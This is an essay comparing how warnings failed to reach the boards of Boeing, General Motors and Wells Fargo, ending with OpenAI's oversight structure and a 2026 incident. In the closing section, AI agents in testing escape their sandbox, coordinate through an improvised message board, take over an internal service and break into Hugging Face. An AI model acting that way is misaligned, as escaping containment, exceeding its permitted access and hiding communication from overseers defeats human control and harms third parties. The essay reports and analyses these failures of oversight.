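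The second reading is hard to refute, because after any accident someone can say that the reforms needed a few more years. It also doesn't fit the removal problem very well. Employees had reported the problem, auditors had confirmed it and senior leaders knew about it, so discovering it didn't require a new culture. Someone still needed to ask, after the fifth or eighth revision, whether the revisions were working, and a director could have done that without knowing anything about door plugs. The first reading therefore seems closer to the truth, though the reforms did give workers a portal that some used.

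Boeing's factories are adopting the new practices at different times, and its auditors already look for undocumented removals. If the reforms mainly need time, these removals should become rarer each year, and be rarest where the practices have been in place longest. Audits of other production lines were still finding unauthorised removals in March 2024. Another expert panel could provide more evidence by asking employees the 2023 questions again, and the NTSB has recommended an independent review of Boeing's safety culture.

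The safety committee's papers would reveal even more. If directors never saw the removal problem, reporting from the factory to the board was still not working after four years. If they saw it and accepted an eleventh revision as the answer, more time would probably not have helped.

It is hard to credit the board with any improvement since January 2024, because the FAA has been supervising Boeing so closely. A harder test should come in 2027, when federal rules will require Boeing to have a full safety management system and the company plans to raise production from 47 aircraft a month to 52. Boeing was making the same increase in June 2018, when Ed Pierson asked it to stop the production line.

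## General Motors: a fatal defect filed as an inconvenience

Boeing's managers at least understood that an unrecorded removal was a safety problem. Engineers at General Motors (GM) knew from the early 2000s that some of the company's small cars could shut off while being driven, but they treated the fault as an annoyance to customers. GM did not recall the cars until February 2014, the month its directors first heard of the fault.

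### How a key could disable the airbags

A car's ignition key has a "run" position for driving and an "accessory" position, in which the radio works but the engine doesn't. A small spring-loaded plunger inside the switch holds the key in place. GM's specification required a twist of at least 15 newton-centimetres to move the key out of run, roughly what a 300-gram weight produces hanging five centimetres to one side of the key's centre. The switch in the Saturn Ion and the Chevrolet Cobalt needed less, so a heavy key ring, a pothole or the driver's knee could turn the key.

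The engine then stalled, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The module that fires the airbags also lost power, so the front airbags might not deploy in a crash.

The most detailed account of who knew about the defect is a statement of facts that GM admitted in a criminal settlement, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). The ignition switch failed its supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002. Raymond DeGiorgio, GM's engineer in charge of it, wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on. The Ion went on sale in 2002 and the Cobalt in 2004. Customers and GM's own drivers reported stalls almost immediately. In July 2004 a 37-year-old woman died in an Ion whose airbags had not deployed.

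In 2014 GM recalled 2.6 million cars with the original switch, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*. *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (Glasscock, 2015), a ruling on a shareholder suit, puts all of GM's ignition-switch recalls that year at about 13 million vehicles, out of 28 million recalled for any reason.

GM also set up a compensation fund run by an outside lawyer, Kenneth Feinberg. Abnormal Use's *Shareholder Derivative Suit Against GM Over Ignition Switch Defect Dismissed* (2015) gave a running count of 119 deaths and 234 injuries. The fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths, while GM acknowledged 15. Feinberg, not GM, set the fund's criteria, which probably explains some of the gap.

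### What the label did

In spring 2014 GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor who chaired the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why the recall had taken so long. Valukas (2014) told the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses. Jenner & Block had worked for GM before, and prosecutors later addressed GM's criminal settlement to Valukas as one of the company's lawyers. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) complained that the report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges". But the report's account of how engineers classified the fault matches what GM later admitted to prosecutors.

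Valukas found that engineers saw a stall as a matter of "customer convenience", because a driver could still steer the car. The engineers investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that the key also controlled the airbags. Certain other GM employees had understood by 2001, according to the Department of Justice, that a loss of electrical power would disable airbags, but nobody seems to have connected this with the stalls.

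Once the engineers had classed the fault as an inconvenience, they had to consider whether a repair was worth the money. GM opened an engineering inquiry in November 2004. In February 2005 it warned dealers that drivers could turn the ignition off by accident and suggested lighter key rings. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch* (Valukas, 2014) records that a committee saw a presentation on March 1 with two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself. GM closed the inquiry that month because none of the fixes was "an acceptable business case".

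One fix GM rejected was to replace the slot in the key with a round hole, which would have cost less than a dollar a car. The key ring could slide to one end of the slot and pull with more leverage, while a hole would have kept it near the middle. GM finally made that change for the 2010 Cobalt.

The label also kept the switch out of the recall process. Investigators took suspected safety problems to a weekly meeting, where two managers and a lawyer decided whether each might be a safety defect. Those that might be went to a review committee and then to three vice presidents, who could order a recall. In the summer of 2005, those at the weekly meeting decided the switch was not a safety concern, so it never reached the vice presidents. The risk that an early label will determine what senior people see also bears on how OpenAI classed early warnings in 2026.

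### Was it an honest mistake?

Some people at GM questioned the label. The Cobalt's vehicle performance manager thought the loss of power steering and brakes could be dangerous and wanted it fixed whatever the cost. GM had also recalled other vehicles for stalling in 2004, according to a congresswoman in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing transcript, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). In March 2010 it recalled Cobalts for an unrelated loss of power steering, and accepted that this alone was a safety defect.

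The most damaging evidence is a 2005 bulletin to dealers. A senior manager kept the word "stall" out of it to avoid attracting the attention of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, so a dealer who searched for "stall" wouldn't find it. GM's remedy was an insert that turned the slot in the key into a hole, and only about 430 customers received one between 2005 and 2014.

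Someone who is sure a fault is harmless has less reason to hide it from a regulator. But NHTSA had agreed that not every stall was a safety problem, so the manager may have been avoiding an argument he expected to win. Most of the engineers probably did believe at first that the defect was only an inconvenience. The belief also suited them, and they made little effort to test it. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that one product safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot.

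### Committees without an owner

GM opened six engineering inquiries into the switch in about five years. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas as writing that the issue passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that the identity of any actual decision-maker was "impenetrable". Employees called crossing their arms and pointing at other people the "GM salute". Mary Barra, who became chief executive in January 2014, described a "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan but nobody intends to carry it out.

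Some GM employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. Notes might have shown who had agreed to do what.

In 2007 NHTSA asked GM about airbags that had failed to deploy in Cobalts and Ions. GM's product investigators did not follow up. An engineer who worked mainly with the legal department began a chart of the crashes and kept it for years. Also in 2007, a police officer in Wisconsin and researchers at Indiana University each connected a fatal Cobalt crash to the position of the key.

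In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch for new cars without changing the part number, and he later denied having made any relevant change. So investigators couldn't understand why the failures clustered in older cars until 2013, when an expert working for a dead driver's family took two switches apart and found the difference.

By spring 2012, GM's classification of the defect as an inconvenience no longer explained its delay in reporting it. That spring, GM engineers at a salvage yard noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned and bought scales for weighing fish from a bait shop to measure the force. GM confirmed the result with better equipment in May. According to the Department of Justice, certain GM employees knew from about that time that they were dealing with a safety defect. The law required GM to report such a defect within five working days, but the company took about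 twenty months.

They spent much of that time seeking a complete explanation, an affordable repair and enough parts. They met outside the formal recall process, under a series of executives called "champions". When the switch entered that process in November 2013, managers put off the decision three times before voting for a recall on January 31, 2014. A 23-year-old man had died in Quebec in June 2013, in a 2007 Cobalt whose airbag did not deploy.

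### Lawyers and the five-million-dollar line

Crash victims' claims gave GM another way to find the pattern, but its in-house lawyers could settle claims below a certain amount without involving the general counsel, Michael Millikin.

| Settlement | Who approved it |
|---|---|
| $100,000 to $1.5 million | A legal department committee called the Roundtable, which met weekly |
| $1.5 million to $5 million | The Settlement Review Committee, which met monthly |
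| Above $5 million | The general counsel |

From 2010, outside law firms repeatedly warned GM's legal department that juries might award punitive damages over the Cobalt's airbags. Such awards punish a company for especially bad conduct, so the warnings concerned GM's behavior as well as the cost of a crash. Glasscock recounts that the department's lawyers did not pass the warnings on to Michael Millikin, the general counsel, or to the board.

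The lawyers pressed their colleagues but didn't go over their heads. In July 2011 they took the unusual step of calling a meeting with the product investigators, and they called another in March 2012 when little had happened. At a meeting in July 2012 a newly hired lawyer asked why GM hadn't recalled the Cobalt. The others explained that engineers were working on a solution, and the new lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could. An article in ACC Docket, a publication for in-house lawyers, notes that junior lawyers tend to use ordinary channels unless they are nearly certain that a problem exists.

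In 2013 outside counsel advised GM to settle a case over the death of Brooke Melton in Georgia, because a jury would almost certainly find the switch unreasonably dangerous. GM paid $5 million, the most its lawyers could approve without Millikin, though that may be a coincidence. A rule based on settlement size was badly suited to finding a defect, since ten similar deaths could each cost less than the limit. Millikin testified that he first learned of the defect in February 2014.

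### What the directors were reading

The directors first heard about the ignition switch in February 2014. Most of them had joined during or after GM's 2009 bankruptcy, and outsiders expected the new board to watch the company more closely than the old one had. But at its meeting that month, the board handled the first recall as routine business, according to *GM Board Seen as AWOL on Vehicle Safety Issues*, Deadline Detroit's summary of New York Times reporting.

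Valukas found that no single board committee was responsible for all vehicle safety, that the board rarely discussed individual recalls, and that no rule required GM's lawyers or engineers to report serious defects to the board. The directors did receive plenty of information about cars, including warranty costs, customer satisfaction surveys and summaries of complaint letters. This information was useful for judging whether customers were happy, and the engineers had also been thinking about the switch as a matter of customer satisfaction.

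GM had set up a finance and risk committee and appointed a chief risk officer in 2010. The officer's list of the top 25 risks included "quality", meaning major product problems that lead to large recalls. In November 2011 the board gave the risk officer's job to the chief auditor, and in August 2012 it closed the committee and moved its work to the audit committee.

On March 19, 2012, the finance and risk committee saw a presentation that listed quality incidents causing customers' deaths or injuries as a possible source of risk to GM. The entry for action required from management or the board was "none". Four days earlier, GM's lawyers had held their second meeting with the investigators about Cobalt airbags.

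### Why the shareholders lost

Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee the company. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the suit in June 2015 and later dismissed the SolarWinds suit.

The shareholders argued both that the board had no reporting system and that it had ignored warnings, the two grounds for holding directors liable for failed oversight. The first argument failed because their own complaint described risk committees, quality presentations and a database of safety information for NHTSA, even as it explained what was wrong with each. Glasscock concluded that they wanted a better system but had not shown that GM had none. The second failed because they could not point to a red flag that had reached the directors, whose ignorance was central to the complaint.

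The investors' lawyers argued that the culture of the GM nod was so widespread that it must have included the board. Glasscock replied that Barra had been talking about managers. He also thought that closing the risk committee, though possibly a poor decision, was an ordinary business decision and not evidence of bad faith. Even gross negligence would not have made the directors liable for damages, because GM's charter protected them from paying for carelessness. At a hearing that March, he had said that investors might call the directors' choices "boneheaded" without proving a breach of duty (Claims Journal, 2015).

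The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the ruling the day after it took up the case for decision, in *In Re General Motors Company* (2016). *The Management Friendly Nature of Delaware Courts*, a series on the blog The Race to the Bottom, objected that directors apparently had no duty to create a "better" reporting system.

GM's committees at least received regular reports on risk and quality, while Boeing's board had no system for overseeing aircraft safety. Boeing's directors also knew about the first fatal crash before the second happened, whereas nobody had told GM's directors about the switch. GM's directors may also have been lucky in their timing, since they won on appeal three years before the stricter Blue Bell ruling. Leo Strine, who wrote that ruling, sat on the court that affirmed GM's victory.

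### New rules and early results

GM dismissed 15 employees, including a senior product liability lawyer. It also changed how safety problems move through the company:

- Jeff Boyer became vice president of global vehicle safety, with regular meetings with Barra and a senior lawyer to help share information between departments.
- GM added 35 safety investigators.
- A programme called Speak Up for Safety encouraged employees to report possible defects and promised to recognise those who did.
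- Senior managers took over decisions about safety, so that a problem would no longer wait for lower committees to agree on it.
- The board created a separate risk committee in June 2014.

NHTSA fined GM $35 million, then the maximum, and required monthly meetings for a year about how the company was carrying out Valukas's recommendations. In the 2015 criminal settlement, GM forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor, and prosecutors deferred the charges for three years.

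The early evidence that the changes worked came mostly from GM. In a speech to staff that GM published, Barra said the new investigators had already produced positive results, but she gave no figures. The company issued 45 recalls within several months of the first one. At a U.S. Senate hearing in July 2014, a senator called the record number "a good sign". It suggests that GM had become more willing to recall cars, and some of the recalls concerned similar ignition problems. But GM was also searching through years of old models under intense public pressure, so these recalls can't show whether employees would report the next defect sooner.

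Average recall times can also mislead. In November 2013 GM told NHTSA that it had cut the average time from identifying a problem to carrying out a recall from 160 days in 2008 to 84 days in 2012. When GM reported this, its investigators had been formally examining the Cobalt's airbags for about 804 days, but the average could not include that case because GM had not yet recalled the car.

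## Wells Fargo: reports that reached the board with the problem understated

A committee of Wells Fargo's board asked how many employees the bank had dismissed for cheating on sales, and in May 2015 managers gave a figure of 230. Like GM's average recall time, the figure was accurate but misleading. It covered only one investigation, while more than 2,500 employees had lost their jobs or resigned over such cheating in 2013 and 2014 together.

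### Eight products per customer

Wells Fargo's retail division, the Community Bank, ran its branches much like shops. Its managers wanted to sell every customer more of the bank's products, such as savings accounts and credit cards, a practice called cross-selling. Richard Kovacevich, the former chief executive who later joined the Theranos board, had started a cross-selling programme at Norwest, a bank that merged with Wells Fargo in 1998. The programme was called "GR-8" because its goal was eight products per customer.

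The fullest account of what followed is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the board's independent directors commissioned. Their law firm, Shearman & Sterling, conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. Sales targets rose almost every year, and managers called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Daily reports ranked managers against each other. In Los Angeles, district managers in costumes formed a gauntlet, and each manager had to run through it to a whiteboard and report the number of sales.

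Some employees met their targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. They forged signatures and moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look used. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts. The unwanted accounts also counted towards the base for the next year's target, so staff needed even more of them to reach it.

In August 2017, after an outside review, the bank estimated that employees had opened 3.5 million unauthorised accounts, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020). Customers had paid about $6.1 million in fees on them, or less than two dollars an account. The small sums help explain why many people at the bank thought the cheating harmed nobody.

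### How the retail bank filtered bad news

Wells Fargo had a chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, and from 2011 its board had a risk committee. But the bank let each division manage its own risks, under the motto "run it like you own it". The Community Bank's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, reported to the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, and only secondarily to the bank's central risk staff. Loughlin could try to persuade Tolstedt but couldn't order her to change anything.

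Tolstedt tightly controlled what information left her division. In 2012 Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, told Loughlin that the sales goals were unrealistic, and Tolstedt told Stevens to stop talking to him. Russ Anderson challenged the wording of the security department's reports to the board's audit committee, telling the head of security that he was making the problem sound "so much worse than it is".

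Other departments each had some of the information. Human resources recorded the dismissals but didn't add them up. The lawyers looked at what each dismissed employee's lawsuit might cost, which was usually little. Internal auditors rated the bank's checks on sales "Effective" because the bank was catching employees who cheated and firing them.

John Stumpf, the chairman and chief executive, took comfort from good customer survey scores. But some branch staff were entering false telephone numbers for customers so that the bank couldn't survey anyone who might complain. One branch manager and her employees caused the deletion of at least 192 numbers.

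The independent directors thought Tolstedt and Russ Anderson had probably wanted the freedom to fix the problem on their own terms and had not meant to encourage cheating. That is plausible, but Tolstedt declined an interview on her lawyers' advice.

### From a newspaper article to the number 230

Cheating on sales had appeared in the audit committee's papers since at least 2002. Most quarters, a report of 50 to 150 pages mentioned it alongside embezzlement and expense fraud. The board also received a quarterly list of the bank's largest risks, often 20 to 40 of them, but sales practices were never on it before 2014. A very diligent director could have found the problem, but nobody had told the directors it was important.

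In October and December 2013 the Los Angeles Times published articles about sales pressure and misconduct in the bank's branches in the city. Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the risk committee, told Loughlin to get involved and keep the committee informed. In February 2014 the committee received its first report that listed sales practices as a noteworthy risk. The report listed 19 such risks, and managers rated this one "High".

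The directors then heard for a year that things were improving. Tolstedt was due to speak to the committee in April 2014 but had jury duty, and she did not present to it about sales practices until April 2015. In December 2014 Loughlin told Hernandez that sales practices were now a "good story" and that the committee probably wouldn't want to hear about them, but Hernandez replied that it did. In February 2015 managers lowered the risk rating to "Medium".

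When Tolstedt finally appeared, she reported that 93% of branches had acceptable scores for sales quality. Hernandez complained to Loughlin and Stumpf that Tolstedt's presentation was unsatisfactory. Days later, on May 4, the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank, and Hernandez asked for a fuller account at a meeting on May 19.

Stumpf told the people drafting that account to include the number of dismissals. One draft stated that the retail bank had dismissed about 1% of its employees for sales violations in 2013 and 2014. Someone removed the figure during a call between the Community Bank and the lawyers, and none of the participants interviewed could remember why. Emails suggest that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, argued that the figure was unreliable, although the head of internal investigations had defended it.

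The committee heard instead about the 230 from an investigation that had begun in Southern California and later expanded to other branches. The Community Bank had counted only people who made at least 50 improper phone number changes in three months. Hernandez attacked that threshold at the meeting, but directors still left believing that the problem was mostly confined to Southern California.

| Date | Dismissals and resignations over sales violations | Who had the figure |
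|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | About 1,000 a year | Stumpf |
| April 2014 | About 1,000 in 2013 | Loughlin and other senior managers |
| May 2015 | 1,229 in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014 | Internal investigators |
| May 19, 2015 | 230, from one investigation | The board's risk committee |
| May 2016 | 1,327 in 2014 and 960 in 2015 | The board's audit committee |
| September 2016 | About 5,300 from January 2011 to March 2016 | The whole board |

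The directors learned the last figure from the bank's settlement with the Los Angeles City Attorney and two federal regulators, which carried penalties of $185 million. By then the audit committee had already received two years of figures that totaled about ten times 230. The independent directors mention this in their report but don't describe anyone on the committee reacting to it.

Stumpf had known since 2013 that the bank was dismissing about 1,000 people a year. He took this as good news, since it meant 99% of employees were behaving properly. He evidently didn't tell his fellow directors, because they first heard of large-scale dismissals when they were given the figure of 230 dismissals.

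Hernandez did much of what the Theranos directors failed to do. He asked a specific question with a numerical answer, and he could tell the replies were poor. But after the directors objected to Tolstedt's presentation in April 2015, they heard from her again in May and October, and objected both times. They supported bringing in outside consultants, but asking the head of internal investigations, who had the totals and did not work for Tolstedt, would have been quicker.

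The directors were also slow to act on their doubts about Tolstedt. In December 2015 Hernandez and Stephen Sanger, the lead independent director, told Stumpf over dinner that she could no longer lead the Community Bank effectively. Two months later the board's pay committee accepted Stumpf's argument that it should treat her like the other senior executives. She stayed in the job until the end of July 2016.

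### How much to blame the board

Hernandez and Sanger were two of the four directors who oversaw the 2017 investigation. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, criticized the result as "in-house" and noted that ISS, which advises shareholders on how to vote, had recommended voting against all four. Bloxham's *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* (2017) judged that the investigation had failed to get at the root causes.

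The four did concede that the board should have centralized the divisions' risk staff sooner, demanded concrete plans with measurable results, and pushed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt. These are fairly mild criticisms for directors to make of themselves. The emails about the missing 1% are much stronger evidence, though, and they support the main finding that managers withheld information the committee had asked for.

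The 2020 House report blamed the directors more heavily. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and the full committee never formally adopted it. The report mostly covers what the directors did after September 2016, when they could no longer claim not to know about the problem, so the two reports conflict less than they seem to. The staff found that the board had repeatedly let managers send regulators inadequate plans for fixing the bank. In November 2017 Elizabeth Duke, then the board's vice chair, objected to receiving a regulator's letters, asking, "Why are you sending it to me, the board, rather than the department manager?", according to the regulator's notes.

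James Quigley, another director, complained to regulators two months after the settlement that the board was spending too much time on sales practices. He wanted less detail in its papers on the subject and said that "less is more". Short, optimistic summaries had just misled the board on this very subject, although directors generally get too much to read. The staff also learned that until 2017 the bank's policy allowed it to use lawyer-client confidentiality to withhold information from its own board.

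Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee likewise concluded that the board had failed to hold management accountable. Duke and Quigley resigned before a House hearing in March 2020, saying they did not want to be a distraction.

### The cap on growth

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, also supervises the parent companies of large banks. It has a team dedicated to Wells Fargo, whose members meet managers and directors regularly and can read internal papers. (People have likened embedded assessors, the outside evaluators with continuing access inside AI companies, to bank examiners like these.)

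On February 2, 2018, the central bank barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, as it announced in the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018). To get the cap lifted, the bank had to:

- write plans for better board oversight and better risk management, and win the Federal Reserve's approval for them;
- put the plans into practice;
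- pass a review by an outside firm, to the Federal Reserve's satisfaction.

Every director had to sign the order. Wells Fargo also agreed to replace three directors by April and a fourth by the end of the year, though Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* notes that the order did not require this. The Federal Reserve published letters reprimanding Stumpf and the former lead independent director. The Federal Reserve accepted that weak risk management had "prevented the proper escalation" of serious problems to the board (quoted in MinterEllison's *Wells Fargo to halt growth over governance issues*), but still held the board responsible for the weakness.

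The cap limited Wells Fargo's assets to $1.95 trillion. A bank's assets are largely its loans and investments, so to lend more in one business, a capped bank has to shrink another or turn deposits away. *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues* (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018) reported that the bank expected the cap to reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million. At that rate, seven years under the cap would cost between $2.1 billion and $2.8 billion. The real cost was probably higher, because each year the bank fell further behind the size it would likely have reached without the cap.

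The bank's leaders hoped to be ready for the outside review by September 2018. The Federal Reserve rejected their first plans in May 2018 as "materially incomplete" and their second in March 2019. Emails that the House staff published show that in June 2018 Tim Sloan, Stumpf's successor, proposed asking for more time even though his team felt able to meet the deadline. One of his reasons was to reduce the chance that the incoming chief risk officer would recommend fundamental changes. Duke and Quigley agreed that his logic was sound.

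The cap gave Wells Fargo's leaders a strong reason to want it lifted, but not necessarily to want a better-run bank. The cap worked only because the Federal Reserve kept rejecting inadequate plans. Sloan left in 2019, and Charles Scharf took over that October.

The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on June 3, 2025, after finding that the bank had met all the conditions (Federal Reserve, 2025). Fed governor Michael Barr credited the bank's managers, "strong board oversight" and strict supervision, according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The Fed ended the rest of the order in March 2026, after a second outside review (Federal Reserve, 2026). That left the bank with no public consent orders for the first time in at least fifteen years, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026).

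### Why the cap worked where lawsuits are weak

Reports that understate a problem tend to protect directors in Delaware's courts, because shareholders there must prove bad faith. The Federal Reserve only had to conclude that Wells Fargo's oversight was inadequate, and it could draw on years of its own examiners' findings.

Insurers paid the Boeing directors' settlement, but Wells Fargo itself bore the cost of the asset cap, which limited its growth and which it could not pay to end early. Each year that its remedial work fell short, the bank lost more profit, and investors could blame the chief executive for the loss.

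But having examiners in the bank had achieved little before 2018. In 2010 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, discussed about 700 employee complaints of cheating on sales with managers, but didn't make the bank investigate further. Its examiners also broke the agency's rules on telling the board when they had ordered changes. In April 2015, weeks before the Los Angeles lawsuit, the OCC judged the Community Bank's handling of complaints satisfactory. The Federal Reserve wrote confidential letters about the bank's poor risk management from 2013 to 2017, but didn't use a power that hurt the bank until 2018. Directors seem to have learned more from the Los Angeles Times and a city attorney than from either regulator.

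The cap did not end the unauthorised accounts either, because Wells Fargo had already removed the main reason for opening them when it abolished its sales targets in October 2016, sixteen months earlier. It had also begun moving the divisions' risk officers under Loughlin, so that they no longer reported to the people whose risks they assessed. And it started automatically emailing customers soon after an account was opened, to confirm that they had authorised it. A branch manager would find it much harder to keep thousands of customers from noticing unauthorised accounts than to talk an employee out of complaining.

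## What OpenAI's overseers can see, and how warnings travelled in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some OpenAI employees had seen signs of trouble in late May. Investigators at Wells Fargo worked out which figure reached which committee in which month. Nobody has published a comparable account for OpenAI, so outsiders know far more about how warnings moved among its staff than about what its directors heard.

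### How safety information is supposed to travel

OpenAI's policy for judging whether a new model could cause severe harm is called the Preparedness Framework. Under it, information about a model passes through several hands before release:

1. Staff test the model and its safeguards.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of safety leaders from across the company, assesses the results and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership.
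3. Sam Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release.
4. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board can intervene.

The SSC's power comes partly from a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025. As Stokel-Walker explains, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, so it doesn't have to show that managers broke a rule.

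Accounts differ on whether the committee must approve each release. Stokel-Walker describes a committee that may step in after Altman decides, while in Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story (2026) it has the final say. This affects what the committee learns, because managers who need its approval have to tell it about every release, whereas a committee that can only step in after a decision must first find out that something is wrong.

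The SSC hears mainly from managers. Peters reported that when OpenAI made it an independent committee in September 2024, the plan was for company leadership to brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. The memorandum also lets the committee's chair attend the commercial company's board meetings and see the safety information that board receives. The original committee, which OpenAI (2024) announced in May 2024, included Altman.

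Most of this oversight deals with releases, but the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no planned launch would have brought it before the SSC. The SSC could have ordered changes to how OpenAI tested models, but only if somebody had told it that the tests were going wrong. European reporting requirements might not cover an unreleased model either, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

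The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks for the process. OpenAI insists that the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

As of November 2026 the Foundation had eleven directors. The SSC members in the table are the four Peters listed in 2024, plus Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026.

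| Director | Background | Part in safety oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce | Chairs the board; chaired the first SSC |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Decides on releases |
| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University | Chairs the SSC; Foundation board only |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | SSC; Foundation board only |
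| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora | SSC |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | SSC |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, former general counsel of Sony | SSC |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Cancer doctor, former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | None known beyond the board |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | None known beyond the board |
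| David Vélez | Founder of the digital bank Nubank | None known beyond the board |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | None known beyond the board |

This group is much better qualified than the Theranos board. Kolter and Christiano can understand a technical report on a model's behaviour without help, and Nakasone ran the National Security Agency, whose work includes breaking into computers.

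Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the commercial company. The overlap probably helps information flow, since directors can use what they learn on one board when they serve on the other. But the Foundation is supposed to supervise the Group, and if it used its power to replace the Group's directors, most of its own directors would be voting on their own seats. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for people on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Kolter's and Christiano's seats are meant to reduce that problem, but if the 2024 members still serve, three of the SSC's five members sit on both boards.

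Of the current directors, only D'Angelo and Altman were on the board when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Helen Toner, also a member at the time, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the board's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying. OpenAI published only a summary of the 2024 outside review of Altman's dismissal, and people still dispute whether the directors who joined after the dismissal got a full account of the review.

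### What staff saw before the break-in

OpenAI published its main account of the Hugging Face incident on August 26, 2026, in a technical report and a shorter blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. They were supposed to have no internet access and, for the most part, no contact with each other. The dates below come from the technical report.

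| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents on the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the message board during a test of hacking ability | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
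| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and warned its developer |
| July 7 | Nothing new | Hacking tests resumed |
| July 11–13 | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Tests continued |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests |
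| July 20 | Staff connected that activity to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face |

Responders knew about the message board on June 27, but OpenAI says that on July 5 the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand that it existed or why it mattered. The internal team had seen the same thing a month before June 27. OpenAI has not said whom the team told, or whether the June responders recorded their findings where the July responders would look.

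That is a failure of escalation, and the way staff classified the problem probably contributed to it. On July 5 OpenAI opened a security incident, and security staff rebuilt the service, cancelled the stolen credentials and closed the hole, as they normally do when a service is compromised. Anyone who saw the incident as a flaw in the service could reasonably have restarted the tests, while seeing it as models working around their restrictions would have raised the question of whether the models would look for another way. By July 8 the agents were back on the internet.

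OpenAI more or less concedes this. It wrote that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories" and may need specialists from several teams. General Motors' engineers had a similar difficulty when they classified a car's stalling as a customer convenience issue. OpenAI's label was more defensible because there was a security problem to fix. OpenAI also kept its label for weeks, whereas GM kept its own for about a decade.

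The June 27 advice is easier to criticise in hindsight. The test asked models to find and exploit weaknesses in software, so a tool that looks for hacking would naturally raise alerts during the test. But the alerts were no longer ambiguous, because the responders had established that agents were using the message board to move into parts of the network that the test didn't involve.

OpenAI's accounts of early July conflict. Executives discussed the incident at a security conference on August 5, and Fortune (2026) took them to mean that OpenAI had discovered the messages in early July and shut down the message board. Three weeks later, OpenAI wrote that rebuilding the service had cleared the message board as a "side effect". If the first version is right, OpenAI knew that its agents were communicating and restarted the tests anyway. The later version is more detailed and probably more reliable,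 though it also reflects better on the people who approved the restart. Both could be partly true if the engineers knew and their leaders didn't.

### Two employees who wrote to executives

A different warning did reach senior executives months before the break-in, when two employees emailed them to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times, which saw the messages, published the story on September 29, and The Straits Times also ran it as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

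The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. Marcus (2026) reproduced this part of the story in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* and argued that the company should replace its management.

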